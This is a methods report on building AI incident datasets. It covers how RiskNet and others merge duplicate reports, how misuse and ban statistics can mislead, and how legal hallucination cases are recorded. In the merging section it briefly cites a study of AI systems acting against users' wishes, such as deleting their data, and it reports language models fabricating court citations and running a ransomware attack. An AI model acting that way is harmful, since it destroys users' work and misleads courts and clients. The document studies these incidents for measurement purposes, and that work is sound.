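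A classifier with two parts then estimates the probability that a report and a candidate describe the same event. The wide part checks whether seven categories, such as the type and severity of harm, are identical, and measures the similarity of ten text fields, such as the actor and the cause. The deep part is a small neural network that receives the embeddings of those ten fields, their differences and their products. Because it sees the content of the fields and not only their similarity, it could learn, for example, that sharing an actor means less when the actor is a company that is constantly in the news. RiskNet adds the scores from the two parts and converts the sum into a probability:

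P(same event) = σ(z_wide + z_deep)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on pairs of reports from the AIID and AIAAIC. For each pair about the same incident, they added three pairs about different incidents. They took these from candidates that the retrieval step ranked highly, so that the classifier had to learn to tell similar incidents apart.

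The language model extracts the date and place of each event, but the classifier's list of fields leaves them out. Two crashes involving the same car model in different years could therefore look like one event, unless the account of what happened shows that they are different.

### Why chained merging fails

The classifier only compares reports in pairs, so RiskNet needs a rule for grouping matching pairs into incidents. The obvious rule is to chain them, so that if report A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to the same incident.

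Suppose report A describes a robotaxi hitting a cyclist in March, and report C describes another robotaxi from the same company hitting a parked van in June. Report B, published in July, covers an official inquiry into both crashes. Because B matches both A and C, chaining puts all three into one incident, even though A and C describe different crashes. If a fourth report matches C, perhaps one about the company's record in another city, chaining adds it and every report it matches. In preliminary experiments, chaining put more than 260,000 reports into a single cluster, while the final collection has only 264,776 reports in total.

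Even a fairly low error rate can chain unrelated reports into one large group. In a later test, the classifier wrongly matched about 3% of pairs of reports from different incidents. With 150 to 300 candidates per report, that is roughly five to nine false matches per report. In a random network, one giant connected group forms once the average member has more than one link. News reports are not a random network, but the comparison suggests that chaining would need a far lower error rate to work.

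RiskNet instead uses a *complete-link* rule, under which a report can join a cluster only if it matches every report already there. If A and B form a cluster first, C cannot join because it does not match A. This prevents the giant cluster, but RiskNet assigns each report to exactly one incident, so B counts only towards the March crash. An AIID editor could attach B to both crashes.

The rule also splits reports of the same event. Suppose instead that A describes a crash, B the resulting lawsuit and C the verdict two years later. If the classifier misses the match between A and C, one event becomes two incidents. The risk grows quickly with the number of reports, since three reports have three pairs that must all match, while ten reports have 45. The classifier found 82% of the true pairs in the test. If its misses were independent, three reports on one event would have a 0.82³, or 55%,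 chance of staying together, and five reports only a 14% chance. Misses are not independent, and RiskNet does better than this in practice, but events with long and varied coverage are still the most likely to be split.

The largest cluster has 151 reports, which is one report plus the maximum of 150 candidates. This suggests that the retrieval limit, not the amount of coverage, determined its size. Zhang and colleagues chose 150 because even large incidents in the AIID and AIAAIC rarely have more than 40 to 50 reports. But AIID editors select their reports, whereas a news archive can hold hundreds of articles about one major story, so RiskNet has probably split some of the most heavily covered events into separate incidents.

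### How accurate the merging is

The classifier's test set contained 244,489 pairs of reports, and the two reports in most pairs covered different incidents. The classifier labeled 14,959 pairs as matches with a precision of 0.51, so about half of those matches were wrong. Its reported accuracy of 96.3% was only slightly higher than the 96.2% that a program would have scored by rejecting every pair.

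A precision of 0.51 is less damaging than it looks because the complete-link rule can discard false matches. RiskNet accepts a match at an estimated probability of only 0.20, which helps it find true pairs. A false match between two reports does no harm if one of them doesn't match every report in the other's cluster. False matches do more damage to small clusters, where a report has to pass fewer checks.

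The final result is therefore a better guide than the pairs. Zhang and colleagues ran the pipeline on reports of 351 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC, and it produced 476 clusters, 36% too many. On balance, RiskNet splits incidents more than it merges them. Because the surplus of 125 is a net figure, there may also have been some wrong merges, offset by additional splits.

The same test gave a score of 0.895 out of 1, which hides much of this problem. To calculate it, Zhang and colleagues paired each reference incident G with at most one cluster P, so as to make the total overlap as large as possible. They defined overlap as twice the number of shared reports divided by the combined size of the two groups:

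overlap = 2|G ∩ P| / (|G| + |P|)

They then averaged the result over the reference incidents. Suppose RiskNet splits an incident with four reports into a cluster of three and a cluster of one. The larger cluster scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 3), or 0.86. The average excludes the leftover cluster, even though it adds an incident to the count. The 0.895 is therefore useful for judging whether similar reports end up together, but the 36% is more useful for counting incidents.

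Dividing the total of 54,386 by 1.36 gives a corrected count of about 40,000, but the true number could be well above or below that because the test data differ from RiskNet's full collection. The reference incidents come from two curated databases and average 3.5 reports each, while RiskNet's average 4.87. Most of RiskNet's reports come from a Chinese commercial feed that was not used in the test. A larger collection also contains more coverage of the same event to wrongly split, and more similar events to wrongly merge.

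Outsiders can check only some of this. Zhang and colleagues have published their code, their test sets and a sample of the data, but researchers must apply for the full dataset and get the licensed articles from the provider. Zhang and colleagues advise anyone comparing countries or languages to publish the mix of sources alongside the incident counts. China News contributes so much that a count without that breakdown would be hard to interpret.

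### RiskNet's labels

RiskNet assigns each incident a risk level from the EU AI Act, one or more types of risk, and a cause. The cause records whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. For the training data, a language model proposed labels for 2,285 incidents and experts reviewed them. Two experts labelled each incident, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa was 0.74, which counts as substantial agreement. Agreement might have been lower without the model's suggestions, since seeing the same suggestion can lead two people to the same answer.

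A fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen3 then labelled all the incidents, using summaries of up to five reports for each. On test incidents, it chose the correct risk level only 54% of the time, so a chart of RiskNet incidents by risk level would be unreliable. It was 80% accurate in identifying who or what caused the harm and 78% accurate in identifying intent.

For timing, the model reached 94%, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.34. A model can get these scores by assigning nearly everything to the most common class, which here is probably harm after deployment, and failing on the rest.

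The most common types of risk in RiskNet are lack of capability or robustness (19.8%) and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (18.2%), followed by fraud and targeted manipulation (11.8%) and false or misleading information (11.1%). The model's F1 score for these detailed types was 0.58, so the small gaps between the first and second types and between the third and fourth are not good evidence of which is more common.

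### Suggesting matches to an editor

Software can also suggest matches and leave the decision to a person. Russo and colleagues tested this in 2025 on an October 2024 snapshot of the AIID, which had 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. Their program compares the title and text of a report with the title and description of every incident, then ranks the incidents by cosine similarity. They used 75% of the data to train the models, 12.5% to choose between settings, and the remaining 475 reports for testing.

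The best model placed the correct incident among its top three suggestions for 98.2% of the test reports. BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by shared words, did so for 58.4%. Much of the difference presumably comes from reports that describe the same event in different words. With titles alone, the best model's result fell to 77.2%. Text length made little difference, with results of 98.9% for reports shorter than the median and 97.3% for longer ones.

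An editor can choose from three suggested incidents, but a program that links reports without supervision must rank the correct one first. Russo and colleagues report a mean reciprocal rank of 0.963 for the top three. This is the average of a score that is 1 for a report if the correct incident ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and 0 otherwise. Together with the 98.2%, it implies that the correct incident ranked first for about 94% or 95% of the reports.

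Russo and colleagues also tested how the model's accuracy changed as the database grew. They added the training reports in date order, in five batches of 571. Accuracy for the top three suggestions was 92.1% with one batch, fell to 88.3% with three, and reached 95.3% with all five. The model was therefore already useful with a few hundred training reports.

The test was easier than an editor's real task, because every test report belonged to an incident already on the list. By March 2026, the AIID had about four reports per incident, so roughly one report in four must have opened a new incident. A program that only ranks existing incidents can't identify new ones, so an editor who trusted the ranking too much could attach a new event to an old record.

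The incident descriptions may also have helped the model, because AIID editors write them from the reports, sometimes in nearly the same words. The description of the incident in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent closely follows one of the two reports that Russo and colleagues print as examples. A report that arrives after the editor has written the description would probably share less of its wording.

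Russo and colleagues also appear to have split the data by report rather than by incident, so the model could have trained on other reports about the incident it later had to find. That is realistic for a new report on an old incident, but not for the second report on an incident an editor has just opened. For most experiments of this kind, Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping all reports about an incident in the same part of the split. Russo and colleagues leave a trial in the AIID's live workflow to future work. Such a trial should measure how often editors accept a wrong suggestion as well as how much time they save.

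### Merging records from several databases

Researchers who combine databases have to remove duplicates again, because the databases cover many of the same events. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* pooled 9,705 articles from AIM, the AIID and AIAAIC, keeping only one article per incident from each database. This rule stops a famous case from dominating any one database, but on its own it would still let the same event appear three times in the pool.

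Allmendinger and colleagues took more steps to merge events across the same three databases. They first joined records that shared an AIID number or an article's web address. They then grouped similarly worded records dated no more than 45 days apart and used a language model to divide each group into incidents. They did not let the model merge two records from the AIID or AIAAIC at this stage, since human editors had already decided to keep many of them separate. Instead, they had the model compare similar pairs of those records one at a time. If it classified a pair as a match, they ran it on that pair twice more without giving it the first answer, then used the majority result.

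A time window like this separates similar events that happened at very different times, but only if the databases date events in the same way. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median lag of 117 days in the listed dates, more than twice the length of their window. If the AIID dates a case by the harm and AIM dates it by a much later news story, the two records may never enter the same group, though a shared web address can still connect them.

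The right time window also depends on the material. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected social media posts about AI systems acting against their users' wishes, used a window of 60 days. It merged groups of posts within that period if they named the same product and the same type of action, such as Claude deleting data, and had sufficiently similar text. A popular tool can delete many users' files within 60 days, so this rule could merge different users' cases. The researchers also reviewed 14 viral incidents by hand to make sure each appeared only once.

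| Dataset or study | How it finds possible matches | What decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | An editor's searches | The editor | None |
| AIM | Ten most similar summaries | Language model | New articles join for four days |
| RiskNet | 150 most similar reports in each of two versions | Classifier, then a match with every report in the cluster | None |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Shared numbers or web addresses, then similar wording | Language model | 45 days for groups with similar wording |
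| *Scheming in the wild* | Similar wording, or same product and action | Similarity rules, plus review of 14 viral cases | 60 days for same product and action |

Allmendinger and colleagues instructed their language model to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". This rule suits a catalogue, where readers can notice a duplicate but will not see an incident that was wrongly merged into another. For a chart of incidents per company, duplicates may distort the results more than wrong merges do, since they accumulate around the companies with the most coverage. A builder can serve both purposes by leaving doubtful records separate and adding a field that links probable duplicates. Analysts can then count incidents with and without merging the linked records to see how much the result depends on the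 merging rule.

Builders should also check a sample by hand. Wrong merges are easiest to find in the largest clusters, where a reader can quickly spot reports about different places or victims. Missed merges are more likely to show up among incidents with a single report. RiskNet has 16,197 of those, or 30% of its total, and builders can only tell which are events that one outlet covered and which should have been merged with other reports by searching for matching incidents.

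## Collecting cases of deliberate misuse

A news pipeline can only collect events that somebody noticed and reported, and people who misuse AI usually try to prevent both. A self-driving car crash leaves a wreck and an identifiable manufacturer, while a fraud with a cloned voice may leave only a phone number that no longer works. Mai (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, points out that crime designed to evade detection is inherently hard to measure, and that the available incident reports rarely specify which AI model the criminals used.

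Many victims also don't report what happened. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) lists embarrassment, privacy and the movement of scams between platforms as obstacles to collecting scam data. If a scammer meets someone on a dating app, continues on a messaging service and takes payment through a cryptocurrency exchange, none of the three companies sees the whole scheme. Failed attempts leave even fewer records. Few people tell a newspaper about a suspicious call they hung up on, and when a chatbot refuses to help with a fraud, usually only its developer has the log.

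Even when a scheme comes to light, researchers often have to guess what part AI played in it. A fluent phishing email could come from a language model or from a fraudster who writes well. Many reports therefore show that someone meant to deceive, but not that they used AI.

### An early model: 191 cases from the media

In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind, Jigsaw and Google.org studied which methods people had actually used to misuse generative AI, since most earlier work had relied on hypothetical scenarios. They defined misuse as the deliberate use of generative AI tools for actions that may cause harm, and included attacks on the AI systems themselves. They excluded accidents and malfunctions.

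The researchers took their first categories from a review of academic and policy literature on malicious uses, then looked for media reports in two ways. They used a proprietary "social listening" tool that gathers posts and articles from millions of sources, including X, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They also manually searched news sites and blogs for reports from January 2023 to early March 2024, combining AI terms, such as "deepfake" and "Midjourney", with words such as "victim", "fake" and "malicious". After they removed duplicates and out-of-scope reports, 191 cases remained. Outsiders can repeat the manual search but not the one that used the proprietary tool.

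Two authors independently read each report, identified the tactics, and settled disagreements by discussion. They revised the categories as new patterns appeared, ending with ten tactics that exploit what AI can do, such as impersonation, and nine that attack an AI system. When a report had enough detail, they also recorded the actor, the goal and the target. They gave each case one main goal but as many tactics as applied, and they describe their reading of motives as an "educated guess".

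| Main goal | Times a tactic appeared | Share | Most frequent tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing opinion | 66 | 27% | Impersonation (20) |
| Making money from products or content | 51 | 20% | Automating or scaling up work (14) |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18% | Impersonation (22) |
| Research demonstrations | 37 | 15% | Manipulating a model's prompts (11) |
| Harassment | 16 | 6% | Sexual images made without consent (8) |
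| All others | 34 | 14% | Various |

The paper's text describes these percentages as shares of reported cases, but the counts in the table add up to 249 for only 191 cases. A case with three tactics counts three times. The 27% is therefore a share of recorded tactics, and the table does not show what share of the cases aimed to influence opinion.

The main finding is that most reported misuse needed little technical skill. Of the 249 recorded tactics, nearly nine in ten exploited ordinary, easily available capabilities, and only 30 involved attacks on AI systems. Of those 30, 28 came from researchers demonstrating a weakness. Excluding all research demonstrations raises the share of tactics that exploited ordinary capabilities to 99% (210 of 212).

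This finding still reflects what the media covered. A fake video of a politician only works if many people see it, whereas someone who uses AI to disguise malicious code wants nobody to notice. Only three of the 249 recorded tactics served a cyberattack, a count that reflects press coverage more than what hackers do. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the press favours sensational cases, that covert attacks may be underrepresented, and that companies may keep what they know private. They also warn that the data are a snapshot of an early period, when most of the misused models took only text prompts.

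### What later collections changed

A dataset that contains only misuse can't show how common misuse is compared with accidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers both. The researchers filtered the AIID and AIAAIC by hand and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two coders trained together on a random 10%, then coded the rest independently and met regularly to resolve disagreements. They found malicious use in 198 incidents (40%), more than any other cause. It was the leading cause for systems that produce images, audio or video, while made-up output was a common cause for those that produce text.

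Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis of 639 AI incidents of all kinds, which found that most harms were not malicious. They attribute the difference to generative AI. That is plausible, but the earlier analysis used a language model and different categories to label incidents, so part of the difference may come from the method.

When a report did not show whether anyone suffered harm, their coders imagined the worst case and coded that. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, instead flags cases where the reports cannot confirm the harm. Flagging is safer because an analyst can exclude those cases and see whether the result changes. The study drew 1,143 of its incidents from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID, so it also depends heavily on AIM's automated selection.

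Collections of deepfakes have the most trouble with proof. The political deepfake dataset in *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) includes alleged deepfakes as well as "cheapfakes", which are made with ordinary editing. Trained students find cases in major news stories and existing lists, then code them. They mostly keep to English-language incidents, often from the United States. Including alleged deepfakes and cheapfakes makes sense for studying political deception, since a crude edit can mislead voters too, but it means the total is not a count of AI misuse.

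Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, collected 112 articles that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 about false content that AI had, or might have, helped to make. They searched the site for terms such as "AI" and "artificial", added cases from Full Fact's internal tracking, and removed false positives by hand. In 33 articles, the fact-checkers were certain that AI was involved. In another 13, they wrote "almost certainly" or something close to it. In the other 66, more than half, they used weaker wording or did not assess the likelihood.

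Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also recorded what kind of evidence each article used. Visual or audio glitches, such as a soldier with three hands, appeared in 68 articles, details that conflict with verified facts in 63, and a lack of credible corroboration in 60. Watermarks, the strongest evidence, appeared in 36, and expert opinion in 19. Some of this evidence shows that the content is false but not that AI made it. If a retailer denies that an advert is genuine, for example, someone could still have made it with ordinary editing software. Watermarks also introduce a bias, because AI tools that add them are easier to identify than tools that don't.

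Politics featured in 71 of the 112 articles, scams in one, and faked sexual content in none. In Marchal and colleagues' data, by contrast, sexual images made without consent were a fairly common tactic. The difference arises largely because Full Fact's staff choose claims that are widely shared or matter to public debate, and often drop inconclusive investigations.

Researchers can study fraud using victims' reports. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) uses 102,054 reports submitted to BBB Scam Tracker, an American reporting site, between February 2024 and October 2025. That is far more than any news-based collection has, but the reports cover scams of every kind, and victims often can't tell whether the scammer used AI.

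The number of AI misuse cases counted can depend heavily on the rule for deciding whether AI was involved. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints in the FBI's 2025 report mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. The same report includes about 62,000 complaints, or 14 times as many, about a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Losses in that category were $7.28 billion. Counting only complaints that mention AI probably misses many cases, while counting the whole category includes many scams in which nobody used AI.

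### What each source selects for

Every source filters cases before a researcher sees them.

| Source | How a case gets in | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| News | A journalist finds it worth a story | Covert, failed and routine misuse |
| Fact-checks | Many people share it, and the verdict is fairly clear | Private messages and inconclusive cases |
| Developers' threat reports | The company detects it, investigates and chooses to publish | Misuse of other companies' models |
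| Account bans | A detection system or investigator flags the account | Undetected users, and what happened outside the product |
| Security firms | An attack reaches a customer or a monitored system | Targets without such protection, and often the AI's role |
| Police and fraud complaints | A victim recognises the crime and reports it | Embarrassed victims, and AI that the victim didn't notice |
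| Hotlines | A company's scan or a member of the public finds material | Services that do not scan |

Developers can see what a user asked the model to do, while victims and journalists cannot. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviews abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and finds that attackers mostly use language models to speed up existing work, such as gathering information, writing malicious software and preparing phishing messages, and rarely for new kinds of attack. But the same review describes a ransomware operation documented in July 2026 as the first that a language model carried out entirely, so older threat reports may already understate what attackers do.

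The most detailed public dataset of this kind comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools for attacks, but only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a network they had broken into.

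News-based collections contain almost nothing like this. The dataset still has a selection problem, because Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue. Long sessions with a coding agent leave more detail than a few chat messages, which may partly explain why 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Attackers who switched to another company's model after breaking in would also appear to have stopped at the preparation stage.

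Security firms' reports can overlap with those of developers. Verizon included some of Guru and colleagues' results in its 2026 report on data breaches, so a dataset builder who treated the two reports as independent would count some evidence twice. Firms' own data can be large but hard to check. For the scam-detection study, a security company supplied results on 59,991 samples that outsiders cannot inspect. It had labelled 19,536 of them, about a third, as "uncertain", and that label covers only whether the message was a scam, not whether AI was involved.

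### Why bans can rise faster than misuse

Anthropic (2025) reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and, in its August 2025 update, 690,000 in the next six months. The count was 1.45 million in the January 2026 update and 11.4 million in the July 2026 update. This last increase, almost eightfold in half a year, does not necessarily mean that misuse of Claude rose by as much.

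The number of bans depends on at least three things:

bans = abusive accounts × share detected + accounts banned for other reasons or by mistake

Suppose the company has 100,000 abusive accounts in each of two periods. If it detects 20% of them in the first and 60% in the second, correct bans rise from 20,000 to 60,000 even though misuse hasn't changed. Faster detection can also increase the number of abusive accounts, because a persistent user who loses one account may open another. A fall in bans is just as ambiguous, so the drop in early 2025 doesn't show that misuse declined.

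Anthropic's two 2025 updates list only violations of its usage policy as reasons for bans, while the 2026 updates add violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Someone banned for using Claude from an unsupported country may have harmed nobody. The wider wording was already in place for the 1.45 million figure, so it alone can't explain the later rise to 11.4 million. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 4% (1,500 of 36,000) in late 2024 to 11% (42,000 of 398,000) in early 2026. This is consistent with broader enforcement that affects more legitimate users, although a change in who appeals could have the same effect.

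Even among the 832 cyber accounts, the share that Guru and colleagues scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. To distinguish better detection from a real increase in risk, a developer could run the same version of its detector on stored logs from both periods, then have people check a random sample of the accounts it did not flag.

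The trend in child-safety reports was even more misleading. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for these reports, received 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning AI training data, and NCMEC found no actionable information in them. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the 380,000 reports Amazon submitted in the first half of the year all concerned known material showing real victims. Amazon said none of it was AI-generated.

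NCMEC counts any report with a "nexus" to generative AI, which includes abuse material in training data as well as material made with AI. Just over 7,000 of the 1.5 million reports concerned users who generated or possessed AI-made material, and over 30,000 more concerned attempts to generate it. Changes in the total over time mostly reflect when Amazon began scanning. By contrast, eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* cites a British-based hotline, the Internet Watch Foundation, which detected more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, up 14% on the year before.

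The choice of counting unit can also exaggerate a rise. TechStory reported that OpenAI sent 947 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, a 79-fold increase. The number of pieces of content covered by those reports rose 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. OpenAI explains that several reports can concern the same user or the same item. The company attributed the rise to user growth and to investment in its capacity to review and act on reports. Its figure for the first half of 2026 was 126,597, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

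Outsiders usually can't calculate rates of misuse from these counts, because they don't know how much use there was or how much of it the companies checked.

### Coding the actor, goal, tactic and target

Marchal and colleagues' fields are a good starting point for a codebook. One of their cases concerns a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be several colleagues. A record might look like this:

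| Field | Entry | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Unknown | Name a suspect only if the source does, and keep "alleged" until a court decides |
| Goal | Fraud | Choose one main goal, and mark it as stated or inferred |
| Tactic | Impersonation | Enter every tactic that the report supports |
| Person deceived | Finance worker | Keep separate from the party that lost money |
| People imitated | Several colleagues | Enter even if they suffered no financial loss |
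| Party that lost money | Employer | Enter "unknown" if the report doesn't identify it |
| AI's contribution | Imitated the colleagues on the call | Describe what the AI did, not how to do it |
| Outcome | Completed | Choose attempted, blocked, completed or unknown |

Goal and tactic need separate fields because one tactic can serve several goals. In Marchal and colleagues' data, sexual images made without consent served commercial goals 11 times, harassment eight times, fraud twice and opinion manipulation once. A codebook with only one category for these images would not show that selling them was the most common purpose.

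A codebook needs more than one field for the target because deepfakes often affect several parties in different ways. A fake advert may imitate a celebrity, deceive a pensioner and cost a bank money. Li and colleagues found that malicious use mostly harmed people who had not chosen to interact with the AI system, so a codebook that has a field only for the "user" would miss most of the victims.

Marchal and colleagues distinguished similar tactics by asking whether the output depicts a real or an invented person, whether it is static or appears to act in real time, and how the actor uses it. Under their rules, a fake audio message in which a politician tells people not to vote is impersonation, while an altered photograph of the same politician is "appropriated likeness". Both are commonly called "deepfakes", so coders need examples like these to tell them apart.

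### Recording what the AI contributed

Builders should record whether AI was involved and how much it mattered in separate fields. The first could take five values: confirmed, probable, alleged, refuted and unknown. A developer's logs or a verified watermark would normally support "confirmed", and an expert's assessment combined with other evidence might support "probable". A detection tool's score alone should not count as confirmation. Builders should record the type of evidence for each value and link to its source.

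"Refuted" needs its own value because people can falsely blame AI. Marchal and colleagues describe politicians and other prominent people who dismiss damaging evidence as AI-generated. If the evidence turns out to be genuine, the person who dismissed it deceived people without using AI. Li and colleagues classify seven incidents as "contested use", meaning it is unclear whether anyone used generative AI.

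A builder can keep cases where AI involvement is unproven by publishing a separate count for each level of proof, as with harm. The Full Fact collection would then have 33 cases that are certain, 46 that are certain or "almost certain", and 112 in all.

How much the AI mattered is harder to establish, because coders face the same counterfactual question as AIID editors. A short scale is probably enough: the AI did something the actor could not otherwise have done, it made the work faster or cheaper, it made no material difference, or its effect is unknown. Coders will probably need "unknown" often, because a criminal's request to a chatbot for help does not show that the answer was useful.

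Guru and colleagues calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding the model's contribution, the actor's threat profile, and the actual or potential impact. If they multiplied these parts, an attacker who built working malicious software but had no known victim would score zero for impact and therefore zero overall. Adding keeps such cases visible to defenders, but it also means that an account can score fairly high without having harmed anyone. A public dataset should list the three parts in separate columns, since a single score does not show which of them the evidence supports.

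### What to leave out

A misuse dataset could help people commit the kinds of misuse it records. A criminal learns little from a newspaper article about one scam, but could sort a searchable table of tools, exact methods and amounts stolen to find the most profitable schemes. Builders should therefore leave out working code, the wording of harmful prompts, ways around safeguards, links to illegal services and any other detail that would help someone repeat the act. General labels such as "impersonation by voice" are enough for most statistics.

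Builders also need to protect victims. A record about fake sexual images should not name a private person, link to the images or include details that could identify them. Builders should never collect sexual images of children, since possession is a crime in many countries and a dataset can cite the official report instead. Builders who copy whole articles, as the AIID does, need to take extra care. An editor can remove dangerous or identifying passages and mark each cut so readers know the text is incomplete.

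Guru and colleagues publish anonymised results by category, and Anthropic shares technical indicators and findings with partners in government and industry. As a result, outsiders can't check whether the labels are right. A builder can reduce this problem by keeping the full evidence in a restricted file, having an independent researcher relabel a random sample from it, and publishing how closely the two sets of labels agree. The public record should state that details were left out and why, so that readers don't assume the source lacked them.

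## Collecting cases of harm from made-up AI output

Court filings are the best-documented source of harm from *hallucinations*, meaning AI output that presents false content as fact. This is because lawyers who unknowingly cite invented cases sign the document and file it with a court, whereas people who misuse AI usually try to hide it.

### False output, reliance and harm

Most hallucinations harm nobody, because the user spots the mistake or never acts on the answer. A dataset about harm therefore needs separate fields for whether the output was false, whether someone relied on it, and what happened as a result.

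*Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 American case that made the problem famous, shows the difference between an AI error, reliance on it, and the resulting harm. According to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, lawyers suing an airline used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented at least six court decisions. The lawyers relied on this error when they cited the decisions in their filing. When the court challenged them, they submitted copies that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and described the harm that fake opinions cause.

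When a lawyer files made-up AI output in court, the client sometimes has the most to lose. Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reports that a defence lawyer in New Mexico, whose client was appealing a murder conviction, filed a brief containing testimony from police witnesses who did not exist.

But Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who rely on hallucinations still win, because they were right on the merits. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) also quotes a New York judge who warned that such errors waste the court's and the other side's time and money. Whether every filed hallucination counts as harm depends on whether the dataset counts that waste. AIM, the OECD's monitor, takes a broad view of harm. In April 2026, a rival firm found invented citations in a filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, which apologised.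 The OECD's entry, *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026), classifies the harm as realized because the citations misled the court and opposing counsel.

Fines are a poor measure of harm because they partly punish how the filer behaved afterwards. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) describes a $15,500 fine in Oregon for a lawyer who cited fake cases and was not "adequately forthcoming, candid, or apologetic". Orders to pay the other side's costs are a better measure. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations.

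### Charlotin's database

Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. It had 712 cases in late December 2025 and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). About two thirds of the cases are American. Vaquill, a company that blogs about the database, gives a figure of 1,492 out of 2,184 in October. Charlotin says his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there.

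Charlotin counts legal decisions. A decision must discuss the use of AI in more than a passing reference, and the court must have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An allegation alone is normally not enough, but Charlotin also includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it, an exception he calls "a judgment call on my part".

The entry for Mata v. Avianca shows the main fields:

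| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Court and date | Southern District of New York, 22 June 2023 |
| Party using AI | Lawyer |
| AI tool | ChatGPT |
| Nature of hallucination | Fabricated case law (10), false quotes (1), misrepresented case law (7) |
| Outcome | Fine, and letters to the client and judges |
| Monetary penalty | $5,000 |

The field for the type of hallucination separates invented cases from real cases that the filer misquoted or misdescribed, with the number of each in brackets. The Mata entry lists ten fabrications in this field, but its written description mentions "at least six" invented decisions. Researchers therefore need to find out what each number covers before adding up fabrications.

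The field for the AI tool gives little information about which tools were used. Of 50 entries that Charlotin lists for decisions dated 9 to 23 January 2026, 44 list the tool as "Implied", three list it as "Unidentified", and only three name it. Any ranking of tools based on this field therefore covers a small minority of cases, which may be unusual, for example because the filers confessed in detail.

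Some entries also fit the inclusion rule only loosely. One, about a 2023 case in Manchester, relies on a legal magazine, and there may be no formal decision. In Mendez v. City of Topeka, the court did not determine whether the brief contained hallucinations, but PelAIkan, a reference checker that Charlotin developed, found at least two. The citations were probably false, but this entry rests on a different kind of evidence from most others.

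The error rate seems low for a collection that one person maintains. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, downloaded 117 American entries involving lawyers in October 2025 and checked the court orders behind them. Pfefferkorn removed one duplicate and two cases that involved people without lawyers. The workload may threaten the collection more than the errors do. Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December, when he told Bloomberg Government that it was "starting to feel a bit too much". He now uses automated extraction and tagging as well as referrals and targeted searches.

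### How a false citation becomes a record

An invented citation can enter a database of decisions only if somebody notices it. Opposing lawyers often do, and judges sometimes do. If neither looks up the case, the filing looks like any other.

Charlotin's rule normally requires the court to address a false citation before the case can be recorded. A lawyer who withdraws the citation quickly may give the judge no reason to write about it, and a judge who rejects the argument on other grounds can ignore its citations. The AI Incident Database (AIID) can record such a case earlier because it accepts other documents. One of its records is based on a Reuters report and a lawyer's own filing, which apologised for "phantom" quotations in a case about layoffs under the Trump administration.

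Even when a judge does write about the problem, the court has to publish the decision and a researcher has to find it. Searches depend on wording. Westlaw, a legal research service, puts a warning on decisions that discuss unverified citations. *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), from the law library of the University of North Carolina, describes an alert that its writer had set up to catch these warnings. The alert stopped working when Westlaw changed their wording. To a researcher who relied on it for a monthly count, the problem would have seemed to disappear.

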